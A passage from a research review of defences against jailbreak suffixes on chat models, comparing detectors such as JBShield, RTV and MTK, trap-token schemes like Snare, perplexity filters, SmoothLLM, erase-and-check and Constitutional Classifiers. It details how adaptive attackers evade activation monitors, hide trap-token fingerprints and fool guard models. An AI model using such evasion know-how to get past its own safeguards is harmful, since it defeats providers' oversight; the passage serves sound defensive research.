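JBShield's detection accuracy averaged 95% across nine kinds of attack and five models. When it flags a prompt, it can also add the toxic direction and subtract the jailbreak direction, which cut the average ASR from 61% to under 3%. Fresh GCG suffixes still succeeded 36% of the time on Mistral and 18% on Vicuna 7B. For the main accuracy tests, the researchers calibrated JBShield separately for each kind of attack. Derya and Sunar point out that this assumes the defender knows which kind to expect.

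Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks on each of the five models, with 50 prompts per test. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0% in ten of the 15 tests, including all three on Llama 3 8B, and the highest was 18%. On the same Llama 3 model, Derya and Sunar found that an attacker who knew the detector reached an average ASR of 46.2%. The ASR was between 43.6% and 64.1% when they recalibrated JBShield with more or fewer prompts, and between 23.5% and 30.7% when they switched on its response to flagged prompts.

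The quality of the attack probably explains this gap. Chance can't, because an attack with a true success rate above about 6% would be unlikely to fail in all 50 attempts. Derya and Sunar's first attack reached a success rate of at most 6.1%, and JBShield would have looked robust if they had stopped there.

### Fifteen similarities to the refusal direction

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which has no separate concepts to satisfy. It measures the cosine similarity between the model's vectors and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 for each of the last five tokens of the prompt. This gives 15 numbers, which they call a fingerprint. In Llama 3's standard chat format, the last five tokens before the reply are the template tokens. If the study used that format, RTV measures the same positions through which a suffix has to act.

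RTV then asks how unusual the fingerprint is, using the Mahalanobis distance. With $f$ for the prompt's fingerprint and $\mu$ for the average fingerprint of ordinary prompts, this is

$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. For two numbers that lie $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard deviations from their averages and have correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

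$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho\, z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose both similarities average 0.2 in ordinary prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together.

| Fingerprint | $z_1, z_2$ | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 1, 1 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 1, −1 | 0.14 | 4.5 |

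Neither number in the fingerprint (0.3, 0.1) is unusual by itself, but the combination is very unusual because one similarity is high while the other is low. A suffix that disturbs some layers more than others should stand out in the same way.

RTV computes the distance from the prompt's fingerprint to the average harmless fingerprint and to the average harmful one, and keeps the smaller distance. It flags the prompt if that distance exceeds a threshold that only 5% of ordinary prompts in the calibration set exceed. Plain harmful requests mostly pass, so the model itself has to refuse them. Calibration used 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks, so the defender doesn't need to know what kind of attack to expect.

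On 164 suffixes that had beaten or been aimed at JBShield, RTV's AUROC was 0.99. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so 0.5 would be guessing. RTV caught all 164 suffixes at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 81% of them at 1%. However, this was a static test, because the suffixes targeted a different detector. RTV did less well on some standard attacks, including ordinary GCG suffixes:

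| Detection accuracy on Llama 3 8B (%) | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN (readable prompts from an evolutionary search) | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |
| Six other kinds | 91–100 | 96–100 |

RTV also gains little from combining layers in these static tests, since layer 18 alone caught 97.6% of the 164 suffixes. Combining layers might help more against an adaptive attacker, but showing that would require an adaptive attack on the one-layer version.

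Derya and Sunar tested RTV against adaptive attacks by an attacker with full knowledge of it. They tried two attacks on 100 requests each, building a separate suffix for each request. The attacks had an ASR of 4% and 7%, compared with 53.4% for their best attack on JBShield, and took 13 times as many search steps. With only 100 requests, the 95% interval for the 7% figure is about 3% to 14%.

The stronger attack averaged 514.5 steps per request against a limit of 600, but this mostly reflects failures, as its successes averaged only 181. This suggests that searching for longer would gain the attacker little. It is weaker evidence about what a better attack would gain, since the same researchers improved from 6.1% to 53.4% against JBShield by changing the attack.

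### Does looking normal conflict with getting an answer?

Derya and Sunar think RTV resists attack because the attacker's two goals conflict. A suffix has to suppress refusal to get an answer, and has to match the similarities of harmless prompts to escape detection. They argue that suppressing refusal moves the similarities away from those of harmless prompts, so a suffix can rarely do both. If this were right, RTV would have an advantage that no improvement in the attacker's search could remove.

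The geometry doesn't support the argument, because a suffix can make refusal less likely and keep the component along the refusal direction normal at the same time. Models comply with harmless prompts, so these prompts already have a small refusal component. If the component is about 1 for harmless prompts and 5 for harmful ones, a suffix that lowers a harmful request from 5 to 3 makes refusal less likely but produces a value that neither group normally has. Lowering it to 1 would make refusal even less likely and produce a value typical of harmless prompts.

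Inconsistent signs may explain the disagreement. The study defines the refusal direction in the usual way, so harmful prompts should lie further along it than harmless ones. But in its plots, harmless prompts have positive similarities and harmful ones negative, as if the direction had been reversed. The conflict appears only if one interprets the plotted harmless values using the direction as defined. If either sign convention is used throughout, the attacks at layer 18 lie between the harmless and harmful prompts.

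The adaptive test results are also evidence against a conflict between looking harmless and getting the model to comply. Of 200 suffixes, 11 escaped RTV, and the model complied in all 11 cases. If looking harmless made compliance harder, we would expect the model to have refused in some of those cases.

RTV's results therefore need another explanation. In the plots, suffixes that look halfway harmless at layer 18 look more like harmful prompts by layer 32. This suggests that a suffix may be able to change the refusal component where it affects the reply without controlling what every other layer computes. That would fit the finding that some attention heads still signal harm during successful attacks.

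Hiding a request may also make the model answer it less well, since the model has to represent what it is being asked to do. Bailey and colleagues found evidence of this in a different task, writing SQL database queries. They could hide from detectors that a model was writing SQL, but the more layers they hid it in, the more often the code was wrong. Many harmful requests in standard tests are simpler than writing SQL, so this effect may protect more against demanding misuse than against easy questions.

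### Following a prompt from layer to layer

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) tracks a prompt through every layer of the model. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) base the method on the observation that the vectors of jailbreak prompts lie near those of harmful requests in the middle layers, then drift towards those of harmless requests in later layers. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts throughout.

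MTK measures this as follows:

1. Collect 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, and store the vector of each one's last token at every layer.
2. For a new prompt, rank all 1,600 references at each layer from nearest to farthest.
3. Record the average rank of the ten nearest harmless references.
4. Compare the resulting list, with one number per layer, with the lists of known harmless prompts.

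If the ten nearest references are all harmless, their average rank is 5.5, the lowest possible. If 20 harmful references are nearer than any harmless one, and the next ten are harmless, those ten have an average rank of 25.5. A harmless prompt might give a list that stays near 6, while the list for a jailbreak might rise to 25 and fall back. For the comparison, MTK uses an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points as unusual if they end up alone after few splits. MTK trains the forest only on harmless prompts, so this step requires no examples of jailbreaks.

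On Llama 2 7B, MTK caught 95% of ordinary GCG attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as questions about preventing shoplifting, while one rival detector flagged 55%. MTK's reference set probably helped, since 200 of its 800 harmless prompts were of this kind and came from the same collection as the test prompts.

A false alarm rate of 5% is still high for a busy service. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 1,000 attacks. In the study's test at several false alarm rates, this would have meant:

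| False alarm rate | Attacks MTK catches (%) | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 930 | 49,950 | 2 |
| 1% | 74 | 740 | 9,990 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 19 | 190 | 999 | 16 |

A provider that refused every flagged prompt would turn away many more honest users than attackers. Flags are more useful when they lead to a second check that takes little compute. HiddenDetect, one of the older detectors in the comparison, caught only 3% of attacks at the 0.1% false-positive rate.

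### Counting attacks that work and escape

Detection rates alone can mislead in an adaptive test. An attack that escapes every detector but no longer gets an answer does no harm, and neither does one that gets an answer only when the provider blocks it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore report the evasion ASR:

$$\text{evasion ASR} = \text{ASR} \times (1 - \text{detection rate})$$

They ran adaptive attacks on MTK and four older detectors, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms. HiddenDetect flags prompts whose last token's vector is very similar to a direction built from refusal words such as "sorry". HSF and SaP learn a boundary between safe and unsafe vectors in one layer, and GradSafe uses the model's gradients.

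| Adaptive attack (%) | Llama 2: ASR | Llama 2: detected | Llama 2: evasion ASR | Vicuna: ASR | Vicuna: detected | Vicuna: evasion ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81 | 4 | 78 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| SaP | 62 | 0 | 62 | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| HSF | 67 | 28 | 48 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| GradSafe | 57 | 12 | 50 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| MTK | 72 | 76 | 17 | 88 | 85 | 13 |

HiddenDetect had caught 83% of ordinary GCG attacks, so its result shows how misleading a static test can be. Its design also helps the attacker, because a suffix has to reduce the similarity to refusal that HiddenDetect measures in order to get an answer. A suffix that becomes better at jailbreaking therefore also tends to become harder to detect.

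Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that both work and escape detection only if working and escaping are independent. For MTK on Llama 2, 72% of attacks worked and 24% escaped, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 0 to 24%. For HiddenDetect it is between 77% and 81%, so MTK did better in this test whatever the exact figures. RTV's 7% does not depend on this assumption, because Derya and Sunar directly counted the suffixes that did both.

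Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that MTK had an 85% detection rate under adaptive attack. On Llama 2, this figure is an average over 27 attack settings. In seven of them, the attack rarely got the model to answer, and MTK detected every attempt. Without those seven, the average is 80%. The highest evasion ASR in any setting was 19%, slightly above the 17% in the comparison.

These figures may also rest on few prompts. The study describes test sets of 500 attacks, but all nine detection rates it reports on Llama 2 for the attack in the table are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, which suggests about 21 prompts per setting. If the 76% is 16 out of 21, its 95% interval is 55% to 89%.

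### Obfuscated activations

All such detectors are open to the objection that a model may have many internal states that lead to the same harmful answer, and a detector recognises only some of them. Bailey and colleagues use the term "obfuscated activations" for states that lead to harmful output but look harmless to a detector. Their attacks often cut a probe's detection rate for harmful prompts from 100% to 0%, while still getting harmful answers 90% of the time. The attacks also defeated detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance, the measure that RTV uses.

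In one experiment, the defender retrained a detection probe after each successful attack. Each new version caught every earlier attack, but the attacker was still finding new ones that worked after 70 rounds. Training the model itself to be easier to monitor worked better. An attack that had reached 95% success in about ten minutes of computing now needed about ten hours to reach 35%. But the probe still caught none of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

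Detectors do not necessarily add independent protection to a model already trained to resist attacks. On a model trained with circuit breakers, attacks designed only to get harmful answers also fooled many probes. Bailey and colleagues suggest that, to beat the training, the attacks already had to hide the signs of harm that the probes detect.

The most striking of these results come from attacks on the input vectors, like the one that defeated circuit breakers, rather than from typed text, so they are less relevant to universal triggers than they seem. Suffixes made of real text, each built for one of 20 requests, only partly fooled each probe. Bailey and colleagues also looked for universal text suffixes that would get past the probes, and found none. Hiding many different requests with one string is presumably harder than hiding a single request.

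RTV and MTK partly address the objection. In tests against attackers who knew how the detectors worked, both kept most attacks from succeeding undetected. Neither relies on a single boundary in one layer, the design that failed in the older detectors. MTK also uses ranks, which change in jumps, so an attacker can't follow their gradient directly. Bailey and colleagues did not attack one detector that lacked a usable gradient, but they expected that a good approximation would be enough to fool it. The attacks on MTK used approximations and did poorly, though Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts in every layer.

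Neither detector has been tested against the attacks on vectors that did best in the earlier work. Derya and Sunar leave this to future research, arguing that it assumes a different kind of attacker. That reason is fair for the strongest results but doesn't apply to the text suffixes, which also had some success. Derya and Sunar also tested RTV on only one model.

More importantly, the designers of both detectors ran the adaptive tests themselves. JBShield's designers also ran their own, and measured an ASR of 0% on a model where outsiders later measured 46.2%. The 7% for RTV and the 17% for MTK are therefore best read as lower bounds on what a capable attacker could achieve.

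The explanation of how suffixes work also suggests checking the vectors at the words of the request. These detectors all check only the end of the prompt or the reply, where a suffix can change the vectors. A detector that scored every token for signs of harm and kept the highest score would give the words of the request the same scores whatever suffix followed them. It would also flag harmful requests that have no suffix, and checking more tokens would probably cause more false alarms. An attacker could still evade it by rewording the request or using a prefix, but not with a suffix alone.

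## Trap tokens that mislead the search for triggers

The defences so far are based on what a trigger does once it is in the prompt, but a defence can also be based on how attackers find triggers. GCG and similar searches depend on signals from the model about which changes to a string help, and the developer can train the model to give misleading signals. The developer needs to know what the search measures, which is public, but doesn't need a theory of refusal or attention.

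The idea comes from computer security, where a honeypot is a decoy that attracts intruders so the defender can spot them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, applied it to image classifiers. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, cut the detection rate of the basic version of their defence to 0%, and also broke it without knowing its secret. The designers amended the defence, but attacks in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) escaped detection again, as the designers confirmed.

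### DARCY: traps in a text classifier

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, brought honeypots to text, as a defence against the triggers of Wallace and colleagues. DARCY protects a classifier, such as one that labels film reviews as positive or negative, in three steps:

1. For each label, choose a few trap words. Good ones move texts with other labels as far as possible from those labels.
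2. Add the trap words to some training texts with other labels, relabel these copies with the label that the traps protect, and train the classifier on them together with the ordinary texts.
3. Train a small detector to recognise the traps' effect in the classifier's last layer.

The second step teaches the classifier a shortcut similar to the ones in SNLI, but chosen by the defender. An attacker searching for words that force the label "positive" should then find the trap words, because they already have that effect. The third step uses a detector instead of a list of words because the search may end on a close neighbour of a trap word.

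When attackers didn't know about the traps, DARCY caught up to 99% of attacks, with false alarms below 2% in most cases. Le and colleagues then let the attacker skip the 20 best candidates at each step of the search. DARCY usually caught about half of these attacks or fewer with one trap per label, but 85% to 100% with five. An attacker who knew about the traps and built a copy of the detector could cut detection to almost nothing when there was one trap per label, but detection stayed above 98% with ten or more.

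Detection fell sharply when the attacker had the detector itself, no matter how many traps there were. In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) later produced triggers that lowered detection by at least 40.8 percentage points on one type of network and 90.6 on another.

### Snare: traps for a chat model

A chat model has no labels to protect, so the traps have to act on the quantity that suffix searches minimise. For a harmful request $x$, a suffix $s$ and a compliant answer $y$, this is usually

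$$L(x, s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s)$$

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model to change how this loss varies from suffix to suffix. A later version of the paper calls the method Snare. The method uses 100 trap tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text. For Qwen and Llama, these are words without the usual space before them, which the models encode as separate tokens. For Vicuna, they are rare vocabulary items.

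For each harmful request, the training draws a random suffix $s$ and makes a second version, $s'$, by replacing some of its tokens with trap tokens. It doesn't simulate any particular attack. Four training terms then shape the loss:

- The ordering term makes the attacker's loss lower for $s'$ than for $s$, so that a search prefers trap tokens.
- The gradient term makes the model's gradients favour trap tokens, since many attacks use gradients to choose their next change.
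- The safety term keeps the loss for $s'$ high in absolute terms, so that an attacker who lands on trap tokens still doesn't get a harmful answer.
- The semantic term is meant to make the search end at trap tokens. Some attacks stop as soon as a reply no longer looks like a refusal, even if it is harmless.

The ordering term is

$$\max\big(0,\; L(x, s') - L(x, s) + 0.42\big)$$

If the loss is 2.5 for the random suffix and 2.3 for the trap version, the penalty is 0.22. The penalty disappears once the trap version's loss is at least 0.42 lower than the random suffix's. The safety term uses a reference level of 2, and if the trap version stays at that level, every other suffix has to reach a loss of at least 2.42. Together, the two terms make a harmful answer unlikely after any suffix, but slightly more likely after one with trap tokens.

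Snare also trains on ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. Its changes are stored in an add-on with at most about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. The add-on takes 16 MB of memory on average and causes no noticeable delay.

To trace an attack, the defender computes the share of a prompt's tokens that are trap tokens:

$$\Phi(P) = \frac{\text{trap tokens in } P}{\text{all tokens in } P}$$

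Du and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of this score on ordinary text, which was 0, so a single trap token is enough to flag a prompt. They want any attack to either fail or succeed in a way that can be detected.

### How often attacks fail or leave a fingerprint

The main test covered Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, with 1,500 attempts by five suffix attacks. Apart from GCG and AutoDAN, these were Probe, a faster relative of GCG; JSAA, a random search; and Transfer, which aims for suffixes that also work on other models. Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it gets a harmful answer *and* contains no trap token. By that measure, Snare cut the average ASR from 53% to 1%. (An earlier summary gives "below 0.01%", but the detailed counts come to 1.00%.)

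| Attack | ASR without defence (%) | ASR with Snare, all jailbreaks (%) | Jailbreaks traced | ASR with Snare, untraced only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35 | 3.0 | 4 of 9 | 1.7 |
| Probe | 30 | 1.7 | 1 of 5 | 1.3 |
| AutoDAN | 46 | 1.3 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 |
| JSAA | 85 | 5.0 | 10 of 15 | 1.7 |
| Transfer | 69 | 30.3 | 91 of 91 | 0.0 |
| All | 53 | 8.3 | 109 of 124 | 1.0 |

Leaving traced jailbreaks out of the count of successful attacks makes sense only if the provider checks each prompt for trap tokens and withholds the answer when it finds one. This check is easy to add, but without it 8.3% of attacks still get a harmful answer, and the provider can only use tracing to work out afterwards what happened.

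The overall tracing rate of 87.9% also depends heavily on the Transfer attack, which produced 91 of the 124 jailbreaks. Snare traced all 91 of these but only 18 of the other 33. Of the five attacks, Transfer is the closest to a search for a universal trigger, because it optimises over 50 requests at once. If the same suffix was used for many requests, the 91 jailbreaks may come from only a few suffixes, and Transfer's perfect tracing rate would be much less certain.

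Across three sets of harmless text, Snare falsely flagged at most 0.38% of inputs on Qwen and Llama, but 3.3% to 6.4% on Vicuna, where it has to match trap tokens as strings of letters. A stricter threshold would reduce these false traces but lose most of the real ones. At a threshold of 0.03, Snare traced only 4% of jailbreaks, and the untraced ASR rose to 8.1%.

None of the three sets is program code, where words often follow a bracket, a dot or a line break instead of a space. The trap tokens for Qwen and Llama could be much more common in code, so a provider whose customers write code would need to measure false traces again.

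The effect on utility varied by model and benchmark. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen, but by 4.2 for Vicuna. On ARC-C, a test of school science questions, Qwen's score fell by 4.2 points while Llama's rose by 6.2.

### What the traps contribute

Trap tokens attract the search. In a test with GCG on 100 requests to Qwen, 20% of the final prompts contained a trap token, compared with none on the undefended model. But the other 80% of the searches failed without ending on a trap token.

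Tests that left out parts of the training also suggest that most of the protection comes from a general rise in the attacker's loss, and that the traps mainly supply the fingerprints. Removing any one of the four terms cut the share of prompts with trap tokens from 20% to between 5% and 10%, but ASR never rose above 1%. Removing two terms at a time raised ASR to at most 2%.

Ordinary refusal training does not explain Snare's protection. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same harmful requests with a plain refusal objective, and AutoDAN still succeeded 62% of the time on Qwen, 14% on Llama and 20% on Vicuna. With Snare, AutoDAN's untraced ASR was at most 1% on each model. Training against the quantity the search measures worked much better here than training the model to refuse more firmly. This is good evidence for defending against the search.

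### Attackers who know the trap tokens

Du and colleagues ran three adaptive tests, all with GCG on Qwen. In one, they gave the attacker a list of some or all of the trap tokens to avoid. In another, they penalised the search for using trap tokens. In the third, they gave the attacker the full list and up to eight times as many steps.

| Attacker | ASR (%) | Prompts with a trap token (%) |
|---|---|---|
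| Knows 20% of the trap tokens | 0 | 28 |
| Knows 60% | 0 | 8 |
| Knows all of them | 0 | 1 |
| Penalises trap tokens in the search | 0 | 14 |
| Knows all of them, 4,000 steps | 0 | – |

An attacker who knows the full list of trap tokens leaves almost no fingerprints, so the defence can then work only by making attacks fail. Du and colleagues point out that it still makes them fail, and conclude that its resilience does not depend on tracing alone.

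The tests are too narrow to establish this. GCG succeeded only 28% of the time on Qwen even without a defence, compared with 94% for JSAA. The adaptive tests therefore used a weaker attack than JSAA, which had already sometimes succeeded against the defence, with an untraced ASR of 5% on the defended Qwen without any adaptation. If each adaptive test had 100 requests, like the main test, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

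More steps might also help the attacker eventually. The average loss fell by about 0.12 with each doubling, from 1.19 at 1,000 steps to 1.07 at 2,000 and 0.95 at 4,000, and showed no sign of levelling off. Changing the design of the attack made the difference against JBShield, but none of these tests did that.

The most informative missing test is the Transfer attack run by someone who knows the trap tokens. Transfer got harmful answers 30% of the time, and the headline figure excludes these answers only because of the fingerprints. If the attack works as well without trap tokens, Snare's average ASR is closer to 8% than to 1%.

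### Can the trap tokens stay secret?

The same tokens recur in successful suffixes, so an attacker who runs many searches against the defended model may be able to guess some of the traps. Carlini estimated the secret of the image defence in a similar way. Le and colleagues found that repeated searches revealed less about DARCY's traps, because they usually ended on the same few.

Publishing the weights creates another risk. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals, without running the suspect models, and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes acted on it. A token from the planted trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. Because a trap token resembles a planted trigger, the method might seem to expose Snare.

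Khilar in its present form probably would not find Snare's traps, because it reads the input weights of the MLPs and Snare changes only attention weights. An attempt to read triggers from changes in attention weights failed. Whoever plants a trigger can also hide it, with no downside, by training against Khilar's ranking, and a defender could presumably hide traps the same way.

An attacker who can compare the defended and undefended models already has the undefended one, so breaking the defended one matters only if it offers something more, such as access to another company's service.

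### Attackers who never meet the traps

Traps can attract only a search that uses the defended model. A search on the undefended model isn't steered towards trap tokens, so tracing should rarely catch the suffixes it produces. According to Du and colleagues, these suffixes don't need tracing because they don't work on the defended model. Suffixes built on the original models had an attack success rate of zero on the defended versions.

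This is a useful result, but the traps may contribute little to it. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes often fail even on a closely related model, so any retraining might have stopped these from working. Testing the same suffixes on the models with plain refusal training would show how much Snare adds.

The effect on other companies' models is mixed. Suffixes built on the defended Llama succeeded 8.0% of the time on four other open models, down from 20.8% for suffixes built on the undefended version. But for suffixes built on Qwen, the average success rate rose from 10.0% to 14.5% with the defense, mostly because the rate on one target, Yi-1.5 9B, rose from 25% to 51%. Du and colleagues reply that the suffixes from Qwen and Vicuna still carry fingerprints, though those from Llama don't. Another provider can use a fingerprint only if it knows which tokens to look for.

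Fluent attacks are a clearer limit, because an attacker who needs readable text can use few odd tokens. Du and colleagues acknowledge that tracing works only for suffix searches, but Snare still blocked many other attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 38% to 4% for hand-written jailbreaks, from 41% to 8% for DrAttack, which rewords and restructures the request, and from 17% to 6% for PAIR. The last two did better on Qwen, where DrAttack still succeeded 21% of the time and PAIR's success rate fell only from 14% to 10%.

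### Misleading the attacker's success check

Fluent attacks usually rely on another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defender can mislead that judge without trap tokens. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, replace refusals with harmless answers that look like successful jailbreaks, so the attack stops too early. Across four attacks and four sets of requests, this lowered the average ASR by 11 to 61 points, depending on the model. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a whole conversation, still succeeded up to 80% of the time. Snare has a similar effect on AutoDAN, whose own check was wrong 96% to 100% of the times it reported success.

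An attacker who reads the answers can continue the search. The method of Zhao and colleagues also has a drawback for honest users, because a harmless request that the model would have wrongly refused may get a fake answer instead of a plain refusal.

In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train the model to avoid both useful harmful answers and useless ones that only look harmful, but to prefer the useless ones if an attack gets through. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in seven of eight settings, and by about 12 percentage points on average across all eight. In the remaining setting, where an attacker that learned from its earlier attempts targeted Llama 3 with circuit breakers, ASR rose from 47.4% to 54.6%. Against Qwen3 8B with circuit breakers, the same kind of attacker obtained answers that human raters scored at 0.84 out of 4 for usefulness, down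 from 1.95.

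## Defences around the model that need no explanation of the trigger

A trigger can cause harm only when a harmful answer reaches someone who can use it, so a provider can leave the model unchanged and check the text that goes in and comes out. The strongest argument for this approach is that an attack succeeds only if the answer contains information a person can read and use, and a filter can check that same answer regardless of how the suffix affects attention or refusal.

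A filter also doesn't depend on a theory of triggers being right. The explanation of how attention sinks lead to lost refusal is weakly supported in places and comes mostly from research on small open models. If a new model refuses in some other way, hijacking suppression may stop working, but a filter that recognises instructions for making a nerve agent will still recognise them. The same filter covers suffixes, role-play and attacks not yet invented, and the provider can replace it without retraining the model.

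The main objection to filters is that most modern ones are language models too, so they can have universal triggers of their own. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *PRP* by finding strings that make a guard model pass harmful text and getting the protected model to include one in its answer. Keeping the filter's weights private makes the attack harder, but it sometimes worked even without access to the guard model.

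### Filters for gibberish

The earliest filters exploited the fact that GCG suffixes look like nonsense. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas proposed measuring this with perplexity in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, as did Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

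$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives each token of an ordinary request a probability of 1 in 20, the request's perplexity is 20. If it gives each token of a suffix a probability of 1 in 5,000, the suffix's perplexity is 5,000. Together, a 20-token request and a 20-token suffix have a perplexity of 316, which stands out. But if the same suffix follows 180 tokens of ordinary text, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 35. Jain and colleagues therefore also computed perplexity over short windows of the prompt.

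Perplexity filters block some honest users, because program code, lists of part numbers and rare languages can have high perplexity too. Triggers also don't have to be gibberish. GCG produces gibberish because its search doesn't reward fluency, but AutoDAN and PAIR produce readable prompts that a perplexity filter lets through.

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues introduced in 2023, exploits the fragility of GCG suffixes to character changes. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes a share of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on all of them. If most copies lead to a refusal, the user gets a refusal. This cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on several models.

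SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that a suffix stops working once a certain number of its characters change. Suppose a suffix has 100 characters and SmoothLLM changes each with a probability of 10%. If five changes are enough to break the suffix, about 98% of the copies will be safe and the attacker will almost never win the vote. If breaking it takes 15 changes, only 7% of the copies will be safe. The suffixes that GCG finds by default are fragile, but an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can look for ones that survive more changes. The defence also multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of copies, and the changed characters worsen answers to ordinary prompts.

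### Erase-and-check and its guarantee

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, found a guarantee that assumes nothing about a suffix except its maximum length. Their method, erase-and-check, needs a filter $g$ that returns 1 for a text it considers harmful and 0 otherwise. To protect against suffixes of up to $d$ tokens, it checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, and so on until it has erased $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions:

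$$E_d(P) = \max_{0 \le i \le d}\; g(P \text{ without its last } i \text{ tokens})$$

The proof is short. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request $P$ when it stands alone, and an attacker adds a suffix $\alpha$ of $k$ tokens, with $k \le d$. One of the checks erases exactly $k$ tokens, which leaves $P$, so

$$E_d(P + \alpha) \;\ge\; g(P) = 1$$

If the filter catches 95% of plain harmful requests, erase-and-check catches at least 95% of the same requests with any suffix of up to $d$ tokens. This holds even if the attacker has white-box access to the model and the filter, because the attacker can't stop erase-and-check from running the filter on the bare request.

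For a 20-token suffix, the method needs 21 checks. The number rises quickly if the attacker can put the trigger elsewhere. In a 40-token prompt, a single block of up to 20 tokens at an unknown position requires 611 checks. If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt, the method needs about 619 billion checks.

In the suffix case, the 21 checks don't have to take 21 times the computation of one. A filter that reads from left to right and outputs a score after every token can do them all in one pass, since later tokens can't change earlier scores. However, the filter would need to be trained to classify unfinished text well.

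More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The true figure should be lower, because the 21 versions are so similar. But shortening a prompt can also make it look harmful when it isn't. "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" is a routine programming question, but removing its last three words leaves "How do I kill a child", which a filter could flag.

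The guarantee covers only requests that the filter already recognises, so it does not apply when an attacker fools the filter by rewording the request instead of adding a suffix. The quality of the filter therefore matters more than the erasing, and later work has concentrated on building better filters.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented commercial filters come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how two other language models guard a chat model. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold.

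The "constitution" is a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each kind. Anthropic then translates these examples, rewords them and wraps them in known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results and a large pool of harmless text. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add it to the list and generate more examples, without finding out how any attack works inside the model.

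Sharma and colleagues set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. The definition is wider than that of a universal trigger, because a strategy need not be a fixed string. It is also stricter, because most of the suffixes in the study by Ben-Tov and colleagues worked on too few requests to qualify. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because someone without training who wants to build a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%.

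To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of key facts. For most of the programme, participants could revise a submission once after learning which answers had counted.

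They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no one got more than six, even across all of that person's reports. One apparent universal jailbreak was due to a software error that released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer.

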